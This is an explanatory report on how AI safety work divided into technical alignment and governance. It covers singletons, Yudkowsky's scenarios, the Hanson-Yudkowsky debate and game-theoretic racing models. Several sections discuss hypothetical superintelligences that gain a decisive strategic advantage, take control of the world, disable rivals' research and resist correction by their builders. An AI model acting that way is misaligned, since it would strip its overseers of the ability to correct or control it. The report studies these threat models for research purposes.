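# How the AI safety community divided its work between technical alignment and AI governance

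## The two kinds of work and the people who do them

People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, have divided their work between technical alignment and AI governance. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, even when the systems are more capable than the designers. AI governance is work on the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Alignment researchers treat the danger mainly as an unsolved engineering problem, while governance researchers look more at the incentives of companies and states and how to change them. This report examines what caused the split and how opinion shifted on which of the two problems dominates.

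Supervision is a typical alignment task. Developers train a language model partly by having people compare its answers and rewarding the ones they prefer, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), points out that people will lose this ability once models outperform them. Suppose a model writes a program too long and intricate for any engineer to follow. A reviewer who misses a hidden flaw will reward the program anyway, and repeated training will then favour programs that look right, whether or not they are. Alignment researchers try to find a training method that still rewards correct programs.

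Governance tasks are different. Someone drafting a law like California's SB 53, which covers the safety practices of large AI developers, has to decide how large a developer must be before the law applies, and what happens if its published safety plan is bad. Governance also includes work outside the law. In 2020, Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined the term in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* to include politics, norms and institutions of every kind, "not just governments". This definition covers a company's own rule about when to stop training a model.

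Muehlhauser offered an example from nuclear weapons policy as evidence that governance can reduce a catastrophic risk from technology. In 1991 two foundations paid for a study of the Soviet arsenal, and the researchers briefed two US senators. The law that followed had helped to eliminate more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Muehlhauser added that he was not proposing arms control for AI.

### Why two careful companies might both rush

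Governance may be needed to prevent a disaster even if no company wants one. The usual explanation is that AI developers face a coordination problem, in which each party, by acting sensibly for itself, helps bring about a result that all of them would rather avoid.

Suppose two companies are building the same kind of system, and each can either spend an extra year on testing or skip it. If both test, each gets a result worth 3. If both skip, neither gains an advantage and their products are riskier, so each gets 1. If only one skips, it takes the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0. (The numbers are invented; only their order matters.) Each company does better by skipping whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests and 1 instead of 0 if the rival skips. So both skip and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by testing.

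*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a somewhat looser definition, which requires only that each company does better by skipping tests given what it *expects* the other to do, so trust matters. Suppose customers shun a product that skipped the tests its rival passed, and skipping alone brings in 2 instead of 4. Skipping is then worth 1 + *p* to a company, where *p* is the probability it assigns to its rival testing, and testing is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Two companies will therefore test if they trust each other and still race if they don't. Under the original numbers, a regulator could instead impose a 2-point fine on any company that skips, which would make testing the better choice whatever each company expects.

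This is roughly how Askell and colleagues explain why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't all race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and market pressure have made those companies bear more of the cost of their failures. The argument depends on there being a large advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers have done better in many markets, and if the same is true of AI, the problem is smaller.

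The heads of two leading AI companies have described being in a similar position. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too. A month later, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in earlier versions the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

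Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem", another name for a coordination problem, as the reason for the change: if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive said more bluntly in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The reasoning is the same as in the two-company example. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which says in the same policy that the situation has not yet arisen.

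How much this matters depends partly on how fast AI advances. Some people in the field expect a fast takeoff, meaning a rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman AI too quick for others to catch up or react. Askell and colleagues discuss a related idea, discontinuous progress, in which a single new system is worth many years of earlier advances. Progress could also be continuous and still extremely fast. In a fast takeoff or a discontinuous jump, customers would have little time to punish an unsafe product, and courts might be unable to hold anyone liable after a catastrophe. Askell and colleagues conclude that measures in place beforehand, such as industry rules or international oversight, would then matter more than usual, so the engineering inside the leading project would not be all that counted. They also point out that developers have less reason to cooperate in a race they run only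 once than in one with many rounds.

### The safety community and its neighbours

The safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations that work on AI mainly because they fear a catastrophe from advanced systems. Part of it developed in independent institutes, above all the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which formed around the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Another part developed in universities, including Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, and Cambridge, which has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

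Much of the money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It is funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the foundation gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, while the next largest funder gave $60 million. Coefficient Giving sorts its AI grants into alignment and governance. Berger and Oehlsen say in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the foundation entered the field in 2015 and deliberately backed people who disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them.

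Staff at the AI companies make up the rest of the community, and people move between these groups. The political scientist Allan Dafoe was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he now directs "frontier safety and governance" at Google DeepMind, a title that covers both kinds of work.

Outsiders often confuse the AI safety community with the AI ethics community, which concentrates on harms that systems already cause, such as biased decisions about credit or criminal sentences, and on who should be held responsible for them. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces safety to Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writing on extinction, and ethics to older research on algorithms in society, which gained momentum as more harms were documented. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and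 Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reports a complaint from the ethics side that worry about improbable future disasters draws money and talent away from people whom AI is hurting now. Engineers complain in turn that calls for justice are hard to build into a model.

Mostly, though, the two groups ignore each other. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The fields are less separate than that figure suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how far they took up the other field's concerns. They classified 95.4% as "disengagement" and only 32 papers as "radical confrontation". They describe disengagement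 as a deliberate refusal, but such scores don't seem to establish that, because a paper on the inner workings of neural networks may leave out racial bias simply because it is about something else.

The division between safety and ethics is different from the division between alignment and governance. Ethics researchers also press for laws and audits, and many people in AI governance belong to neither the safety nor the ethics community. Open Philanthropy observed in 2020 that relatively few people working on AI governance shared its focus on AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Within the safety community, "AI governance" usually means only work that aims to prevent catastrophe.

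### A boundary that was never clean

Even people in the safety community have struggled to define governance. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe 2019) defines it first as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, and then, more demandingly, as a *good* set of such processes, meaning one that is effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020) describes the field more broadly, as concerned with how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI.

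A critic within the community objected that that formula describes the entire problem of AI risk, including alignment. The critic suggested that people really meant all the non-technical work that AI risk calls for. A defender of the field happily accepted this as a favourite definition, but granted that negative definitions don't satisfy anyone for long. The defender argued for keeping one big category because nobody yet knew which governance problems were most pressing, and because the same expertise, for instance in the history of nuclear weapons, would be useful for several of them. The critic doubted that expertise would carry over in this way, since studying the Manhattan Project reveals little about inequality in an economy full of AI systems.

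The critic seems right that "non-technical" doesn't describe what the work has in common. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, tries to do better by sorting the research into clarifying the problems, identifying the options and making proposals, though it also reports that the field still lacks clarity about its own research programmes. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* still counts organisations as either "technical" or "non-technical", and puts policy, governance and advocacy together under the second label. Some funding didn't fit either category, such as Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which paid for both alignment and governance work.

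The terms for technical work have changed too. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who helped to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, describes the changes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. As he remembers it, people worried about extinction took up the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, and the term lost its specific link to extinction. By 2021 "AI alignment" was the more popular name for technical work on existential risk, and some people had begun to say "existential safety" to recover the original meaning. Now "AI safety" is shorthand for existential safety again. Krueger recently heard a researcher say that he did alignment, not "that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years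 earlier. Political hostility to the word "safety" in the United States has since led some groups to use "AI security" instead. The British institute has also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

"Alignment" changed meaning for a different reason. Krueger says in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that it first referred to the hard technical problem of building a system you could safely trust to act for you. Most AI researchers weren't thinking about that problem at the time, and many doubted it was real. That changed with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. It could translate a list of fruit into French if a user typed the first few pairs and left the last one blank, but it did not reliably follow a plain instruction to translate. Developers had to train the model separately to use its abilities on request. Alignment became everyday product work, and the word came to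 mean little more than getting language models to do what people want.

Some in the safety community also used "alignment" for their whole effort to keep AI from destroying humanity. If "solving alignment" just means preventing catastrophe, governance has no separate job to do, and nobody has had to argue that it doesn't. Krueger objects that a perfectly aligned system still serves somebody's intentions, perhaps those of a company that cares only about profit or of a group planning a coup. He is not neutral, since he co-wrote a paper on that kind of danger and had already told technical colleagues in a 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, that safety is a common good in which nobody has enough incentive to invest. But the ambiguity he describes is real, and it makes older statements that "alignment" is the main problem hard to interpret.

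The main dates are these:

- 2000s: Yudkowsky and a few others argued that the first superintelligent machine would decide the future, which made its design look like the problem to solve.
- 2015: Open Philanthropy made its first grants in the area, and thousands of researchers signed an open letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI.
- 2018: Dafoe published a research agenda for AI governance at Oxford.
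- 2023: In March, an open letter that Moore and Gottlieb quote in *Alignment* called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 2024: MIRI, until then known for highly theoretical alignment research, announced that it would put policy and public communication first.
- 2026: Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone. When it later went public, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion, by the figures in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, a sum that could end the field's dependence on one foundation if even a small part of it goes to AI safety.

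## Why a single first superintelligence made the problem look technical

When two companies push each other into skipping tests, they need an outside authority, such as a regulator, to change the incentive to skip them. No regulator has authority over all the world's companies and governments. In the 2000s, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took seriously the possibility that something, perhaps a machine, would eventually have that authority.

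### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls this kind of authority a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its supremacy and has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and who holds which territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart.

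Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for different forms. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, he would count those values and the people who held them as one agency. A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable from day to day, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and leaving the rest to the inhabitants.

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. Rival states build weapons that could kill everyone, and they pay for them even if no war follows. Colonists racing each other across space might burn up resources that they would all have preferred to keep. A singleton could stop both. However, if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. A badly run country loses people to better-run neighbours or learns from them, but a singleton has no neighbours. Bostrom also thought that surveillance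 and similar technologies might make a singleton permanent.

He called it an open question whether life from Earth would form a singleton, but judged the hypothesis "more likely true than not". One reason was the trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international institutions. This is fairly weak evidence, since the trend has stopped well short of a world government. The other route, which mattered more for AI, was that a group might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) and use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

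If the breakthrough is a friendly superintelligent machine, it would take over the coordination work itself. It would prevent arms races and reckless rival projects, and states would not have to agree on a treaty first, because a successful design would achieve what the treaty was for. Bostrom's note does not draw this conclusion, which doesn't follow from the definition of a singleton, since people could also build a world government. It does follow if the machine arrives before the government does.

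### Yudkowsky's four scenarios

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2007), which became a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), contains the most explicit early argument for putting AI design ahead of politics. Yudkowsky wrote that success with "Friendly AI" should help to solve nearly any other problem. Friendly AI was his name for AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, however capable it becomes, which is roughly what technical alignment aims at today.

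Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to go along with them. A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if even a small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations, to act in a particular way. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to do a specific task.

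Eliezer Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies, which need everyone to cooperate, were unworkable, though people kept proposing them. Majoritarian strategies, which need most people to cooperate, sometimes succeed if their supporters have decades to build a movement, but he warned that history books focus on the few movements that had an impact. He usually thought local strategies were best, because they need only a small group with enough talent and money. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he argued, but far easier than pushing through a global political change.

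Which kind of strategy could work for AI depends on what the machines turn out to be able to do. Yudkowsky described four possibilities:

| Scenario | What an unfriendly AI can do | What a friendly AI can do | What survival requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself | A majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones | Most developers build friendly AIs |
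| Easy local | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself | One friendly AI, with the help of human institutions, can fend off any number of unfriendly ones | Someone builds a friendly AI |
| Difficult local | The first AI past a key threshold can wipe out humanity | The first AI past that threshold can stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm | The first AI past the threshold is friendly |
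| Unanimous | A single AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly AIs | No AI can stop people from building one AI after another | Nobody ever builds an unfriendly AI |

In the majoritarian scenario, Yudkowsky suggested, legislation could require researchers to report publicly how they keep their AIs friendly, or penalise those whose AIs cause damage. Some researchers would still build unfriendly AIs, but the friendly majority could contain them. California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans, would fit this scenario well. In the unanimous scenario he thought humanity was doomed, because a single unfriendly AI would be fatal and someone would eventually build one. He considered that balance of abilities unlikely.

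He focused on the difficult local scenario, in which the outcome depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some key threshold of intelligence. He called this a first-mover effect. The lead can be short. In one of his examples, an AI cracks protein folding three days before its rival and achieves nanotechnology six hours before it, and can then disable the rival's research. In another, the first AI to absorb the internet keeps all the others from using it. His precedent was humans, who are very close to chimpanzees in evolutionary terms but got there a little earlier and ended up with all the technology.

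*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the expectation of a sharp jump to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then find further improvements. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny difference decides whether the process takes off. If each improvement triggers 0.9994 further ones on average, a single improvement leads to about 1,700 in total before the process dies out, but if each triggers 1.0006, the process keeps growing.

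How fast it grows also depends on how long each round lasts. At 1.0006, the number of improvements in each round doubles about every 1,156 rounds. That takes less than twenty minutes if a round lasts a second, and nearly a century if a round lasts a month. Yudkowsky expected growth much closer to the fast end, partly because computers work so much faster than neurons.

### The premise that carries the weight

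Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Some AI will be the first to cross a threshold that gives it a decisive lead over all other AIs and all human institutions.
2. If that AI is unfriendly, it can wipe out humanity.
3. If that AI is friendly, it can stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm.
4. So the outcome depends mainly on how that AI's builders design it.
5. One well-funded project could in principle get the design right, whereas changing what most developers do takes decades and changing what all of them do is impossible.
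6. So people who want to prevent a catastrophe should work on the design first.

The argument depends mostly on the first advanced AI having a decisive lead. Without that lead, it is one powerful actor among several and probably can't destroy or protect everyone. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2008) found some of Yudkowsky's claims about the speed of an AI takeover implausible, but pointed out that the argument requires only that being first is an important advantage, which depends only weakly on speed.

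The leader's advantage depends on how long its lead is compared with how fast capability grows. If two projects are 26 weeks apart, nothing leaks from the leader to the follower, and capability doubles every week, the leader is about 67 million times as capable as its rival. If capability instead doubles every two years, the leader is 19% ahead. A slow-growing project could still build up an enormous advantage with a twenty-year head start, but it is hard to see why its rivals would leave it alone for so long. The argument can therefore hold without a fast takeoff, but it is much harder to believe.

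The claim that a friendly AI could stop hostile ones gets less attention, but without it the conclusion changes completely. If the first machine can destroy humanity and a friendly one can't prevent the next team from building another, the world is in the unanimous scenario, and everyone would have to hold back indefinitely. That is a political problem of the hardest kind. The case for design work therefore required a certain optimism about what a well-built machine could do. (MIRI did come to support a halt many years later, mainly because it had lost hope of solving the design problem in time.)

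Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not, but said he couldn't calculate the probability precisely. He still wanted to plan for a jump, because an AI that stays friendly through one should also stay friendly if progress is slow, whereas plans made for slow progress fail catastrophically if there is a jump. If no jump came, he thought it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs friendly.

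This is a good reason to do the technical work but not to postpone the political work, because by Yudkowsky's own account a majoritarian strategy takes decades. Anyone who waits to see whether progress is slow before starting to build a movement may start too late. Raising a hundred million dollars is also easier than changing global politics, but the money only pays for an attempt at a problem that he described as extremely difficult. Choosing between the two would also require some idea of how likely each is to succeed, and he gave no estimate for either.

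### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson argued against the idea of a decisive lead in a long blog exchange with Yudkowsky in late 2008, which MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.) Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. UberTool plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

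The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team had about as good a head start as anyone could want in what Hanson called the most powerful invention of the century. But its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

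Hanson doubted that only a few missing insights were holding AI back. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If AI progresses the same way, no single project can take over, and one that closes itself off to protect its lead also loses access to most of the progress.

Hanson then listed factors that make competitors' results more or less unequal. Inequality grows when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need one another's products. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less unequal results, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. He advised anyone worried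 about a single dominant winner to promote the factors that reduce inequality. These included antitrust action and companies holding shares in each other, so he was in effect proposing work on institutions.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this, together with the way early wins make later ones easier, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. An AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer, whereas inventing the mouse didn't make Engelbart's brain any better at inventing. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why early wins should help an AI more than they help a human team with good tools.

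They also used "unfriendly" in different senses. Hanson had applied it to a competitor that dominates all the others. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word for a system's final values and behaviour, and that a mind more powerful than any other could be quite friendly if it didn't kill people or order them about. Hanson reworded the sentence, but the difference explains much of why Yudkowsky's problem looked technical. He thought the danger lay in what the most powerful mind wants, so the remedy was to design that mind well. Someone who sees concentrated power itself as the danger would instead want to spread power out, which is a job for institutions.

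Neither side had much evidence. Engelbart's team was a single case, and its tools could not think. Since then, several AI companies have stayed close to one another in progress and freely borrowed each other's methods, which fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky's prediction is about what happens when AI systems do most of the work of improving themselves, so evidence from years when people did that work can't refute it.

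### *Superintelligence* and the control problem

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let it take complete control of the world. It could then form a singleton. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. High intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee that a machine will share human goals.

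The builders of a first superintelligence would face what Bostrom called the control problem, which is how to make sure that it does what they intend. They would have to solve it in advance, since a machine with a decisive strategic advantage could resist correction. The publisher's description of *Superintelligence* presents this as an engineering problem, in which humans have one advantage over the machine, "we get to make the first move", and must try to set up the initial conditions so that an intelligence explosion is survivable.

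People have held back from using such an advantage. The United States did not form a singleton from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, its plan for international control of nuclear technology collapsed when Stalin recognised that the West could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies on the Security Council. Bostrom argued that many of the things that restrain people would not restrain an artificial system. For example, most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine might accept.

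An AI with a decisive advantage might use it, but whether any AI would get one depends on how fast progress is and how close the competition is. Bostrom treated this as an open question. He also discussed whether governments could monitor AI projects and whether countries might develop the technology together. A chapter of *Superintelligence* covers multipolar scenarios, in which many AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates. In these scenarios, people could fare badly even if every machine did as it was told, for instance if cheap digital workers pushed human wages below the cost of living.

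Bostrom also argued for collaboration, partly because it would reduce the haste that comes from racing, so the book covered a fair amount beyond the control problem. Some of its early readers came from science policy. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed it from a policy research centre at Arizona State University and listed "responsible innovation" among the keywords. Four years later he co-wrote the paper on cooperation between AI companies with Askell and Hadfield. Still, the order of Bostrom's argument favoured technical work, because collaboration would allow more time and care for solving the control problem, but somebody would still have to solve it.

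### Politics, considered and set aside

The people who made alignment the priority had thought about politics from early on. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) included a chapter on "Policy Implications". Its table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus.

In the later chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky considered restricting the use of supercomputers for AI research. He wouldn't argue for it, because he thought the benefit was dubious and expected the entire AI community to fight it. He wouldn't put much effort into opposing it either, since he didn't expect the people building Friendly AI to need supercomputers. He mainly doubted that a restriction would be practical. Governments can try to control the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear weapon, but computers were already everywhere,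 and "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". Knowledge was the only thing still missing to build dangerous AI.

This reason is weaker now because the leading developers train their systems in enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a laptop. But Yudkowsky had also argued that hardware and understanding can substitute for each other, so better methods could still reduce the amount of hardware needed.

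He wrote that speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, while slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy. Halting a technology altogether tends to require an *impossible* unanimous strategy, because a single holdout can defeat it. He recommended asking which technologies people could realistically speed up or slow down, and in what order they would like them to arrive. He called slowing AI difficult, not impossible, but judged that the same effort would achieve more if it went into design.

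MIRI followed the local strategy itself and for years planned to build the first friendly superintelligence. The writer Wei Dai argued against the plan at the time and again in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Dai thinks the plan was bad even if alignment was solvable, because a small team working quickly and in secret can't trust its own checking. Cryptographers have published security proofs that the whole research community could check for flaws, and some of the systems still turned out to be insecure years later. Dai also couldn't see what a "sane and moral process" for deciding how to use the superintelligence would look like under those conditions.

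One participant, arguing partly as devil's advocate, replied that somebody was going to build superintelligence anyway. In their view, an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would follow a more ethical procedure but get results no better than those of MIRI in 2010, and probably much worse. This defence relies on the old judgement that politics can delay AI only a little, and it doesn't really answer Dai's question about process. A team that had solved alignment would still have had to decide what its machine should do with the world, and nobody outside the team could have overruled that decision.

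## How models of racing developers brought coordination back

A small team that plans to build the first friendly superintelligence has to finish before anyone less careful does. Its rivals, who may well think they are the careful ones, have the same reason to hurry. The belief that the first superintelligence would decide everything had made its design look like the problem to solve, but it also gave people a reason to worry about how the builders would treat one another before any such machine existed.

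### Early writing about an arms race

By the late 2000s, several authors wanted regulation to slow AI down and allow more time to make it safe. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat this, sometimes citing the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined how far that comparison holds. Carl Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, which was the organisation most committed to the design problem.

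Shulman and Armstrong (2011) thought the comparison failed in three ways, the first being how much the leader could gain. Armed drones don't upset the balance between great powers, because a country that is slightly behind can still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion might upset that balance. The first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs over nineteen years. If AI systems designing their own successors developed many generations of weapons in a few months, a leader who was only that far ahead might be able to disarm everyone else safely.

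Developing AI would also be more dangerous than developing nuclear weapons. Physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether a nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere and found it extremely improbable. Their decision to go ahead is therefore weak evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of killing everyone. With AI, the whole world would share the risk of an accident, while the winner would keep most of the benefit. Shulman and Armstrong added that the powers with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the risk would be the most likely to take the lead.

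They thought it "very probable that these risks could be avoided" given plenty of time and a single careful effort. Yudkowsky did not share that optimism. Someone who does will see time as the scarce resource, and the amount of time available depends largely on politics.

The third difference was that a treaty would be harder to enforce, even though states would have more to gain from one. AI research needs no rare materials that inspectors could track, so they would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout each country. A state that broke a nuclear treaty could be punished afterwards, but one that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be too strong to punish. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use those systems to enforce safety rules on all later AI development.

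In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, began a series of posts called *AI Risk and Opportunity*. The first post listed strategic questions, including how to reduce the risk of an arms race and how hard it would be to stabilise the world enough for people to work slowly on Friendly AI. A researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute answered the list in the comments. The suggestions for arms races included having companies own each other's shares, which Hanson had also proposed, and rewarding the publication of interim results. But most of the discussion was about AI design, especially whether an AI that only answers questions would be safer than one that acts.

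Brian Tomasik, a writer in the same community, argued in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* that governments had a decent chance of building advanced AI first, since no competent military would leave it in private hands indefinitely. He thought hostility between governments would encourage them to skimp on safety. Tomasik listed possible remedies, including better treaty verification, trade and weaker nationalism, but suspected that a donation to research like MIRI's would do more good. He saw international cooperation as an option for donors who didn't want to fund MIRI.

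Tomasik also worried that talking about a race might start one. The post quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government would try to prevent advanced AI. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned these worries into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). When MIRI announced the paper, it noted that Shulman had contributed as one of its research fellows.

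In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works safely with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

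A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

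Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth at most about *s* − *D* to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The follower has no reason to undercut as long as

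(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without being overtaken, so its safety is *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

To see where alignment research would come in, let each unit of safety cost *k* units of speed. (This is an addition for illustration. Armstrong and colleagues have no such term and in effect set it to 1.) The follower now has to go below *s* − *D*/*k* to win, and the leader's safety becomes the smaller of 1 and *D*/(*ke*). With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

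| Situation | Cost of safety, *k* | Enmity, *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Alignment research halves the cost of safety | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Better relations halve enmity | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Cost and enmity enter the formula only as a product, so halving one does exactly as much as halving the other, and the better investment is whichever is easier to halve. They also help each other. Halving the cost of safety removes 25 percentage points of risk if relations are bad, and 50 if they have already improved. Once the leader is completely safe, more progress on either is worth nothing. (Allan Dafoe later took up the general question of when the two kinds of work are substitutes and when they are complements.)

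The effect also depends on which team gets the improved safety method. If only the leader has it, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 33%, compared with 50% if both teams have it. If only the follower has it, the chance rises slightly, to 78%, because the follower becomes a more dangerous competitor and the leader has to cut safety further to stay ahead. Technical progress can therefore increase the risk in this model, at least when enmity stays the same.

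At the starting point, the race gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.25 and the follower 0.05. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, and each would get four times as much, 1 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower. But if the leader took full precautions, the follower could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get nearly 0.8 instead of 0.2. This is the same kind of coordination problem as the one between the two companies that skip tests, and it arises even though the model still assumes that only the first AI counts.

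### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average chance of disaster across all the capabilities that teams might turn out to have. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity, *e* | Range of capability, *µ* | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
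|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

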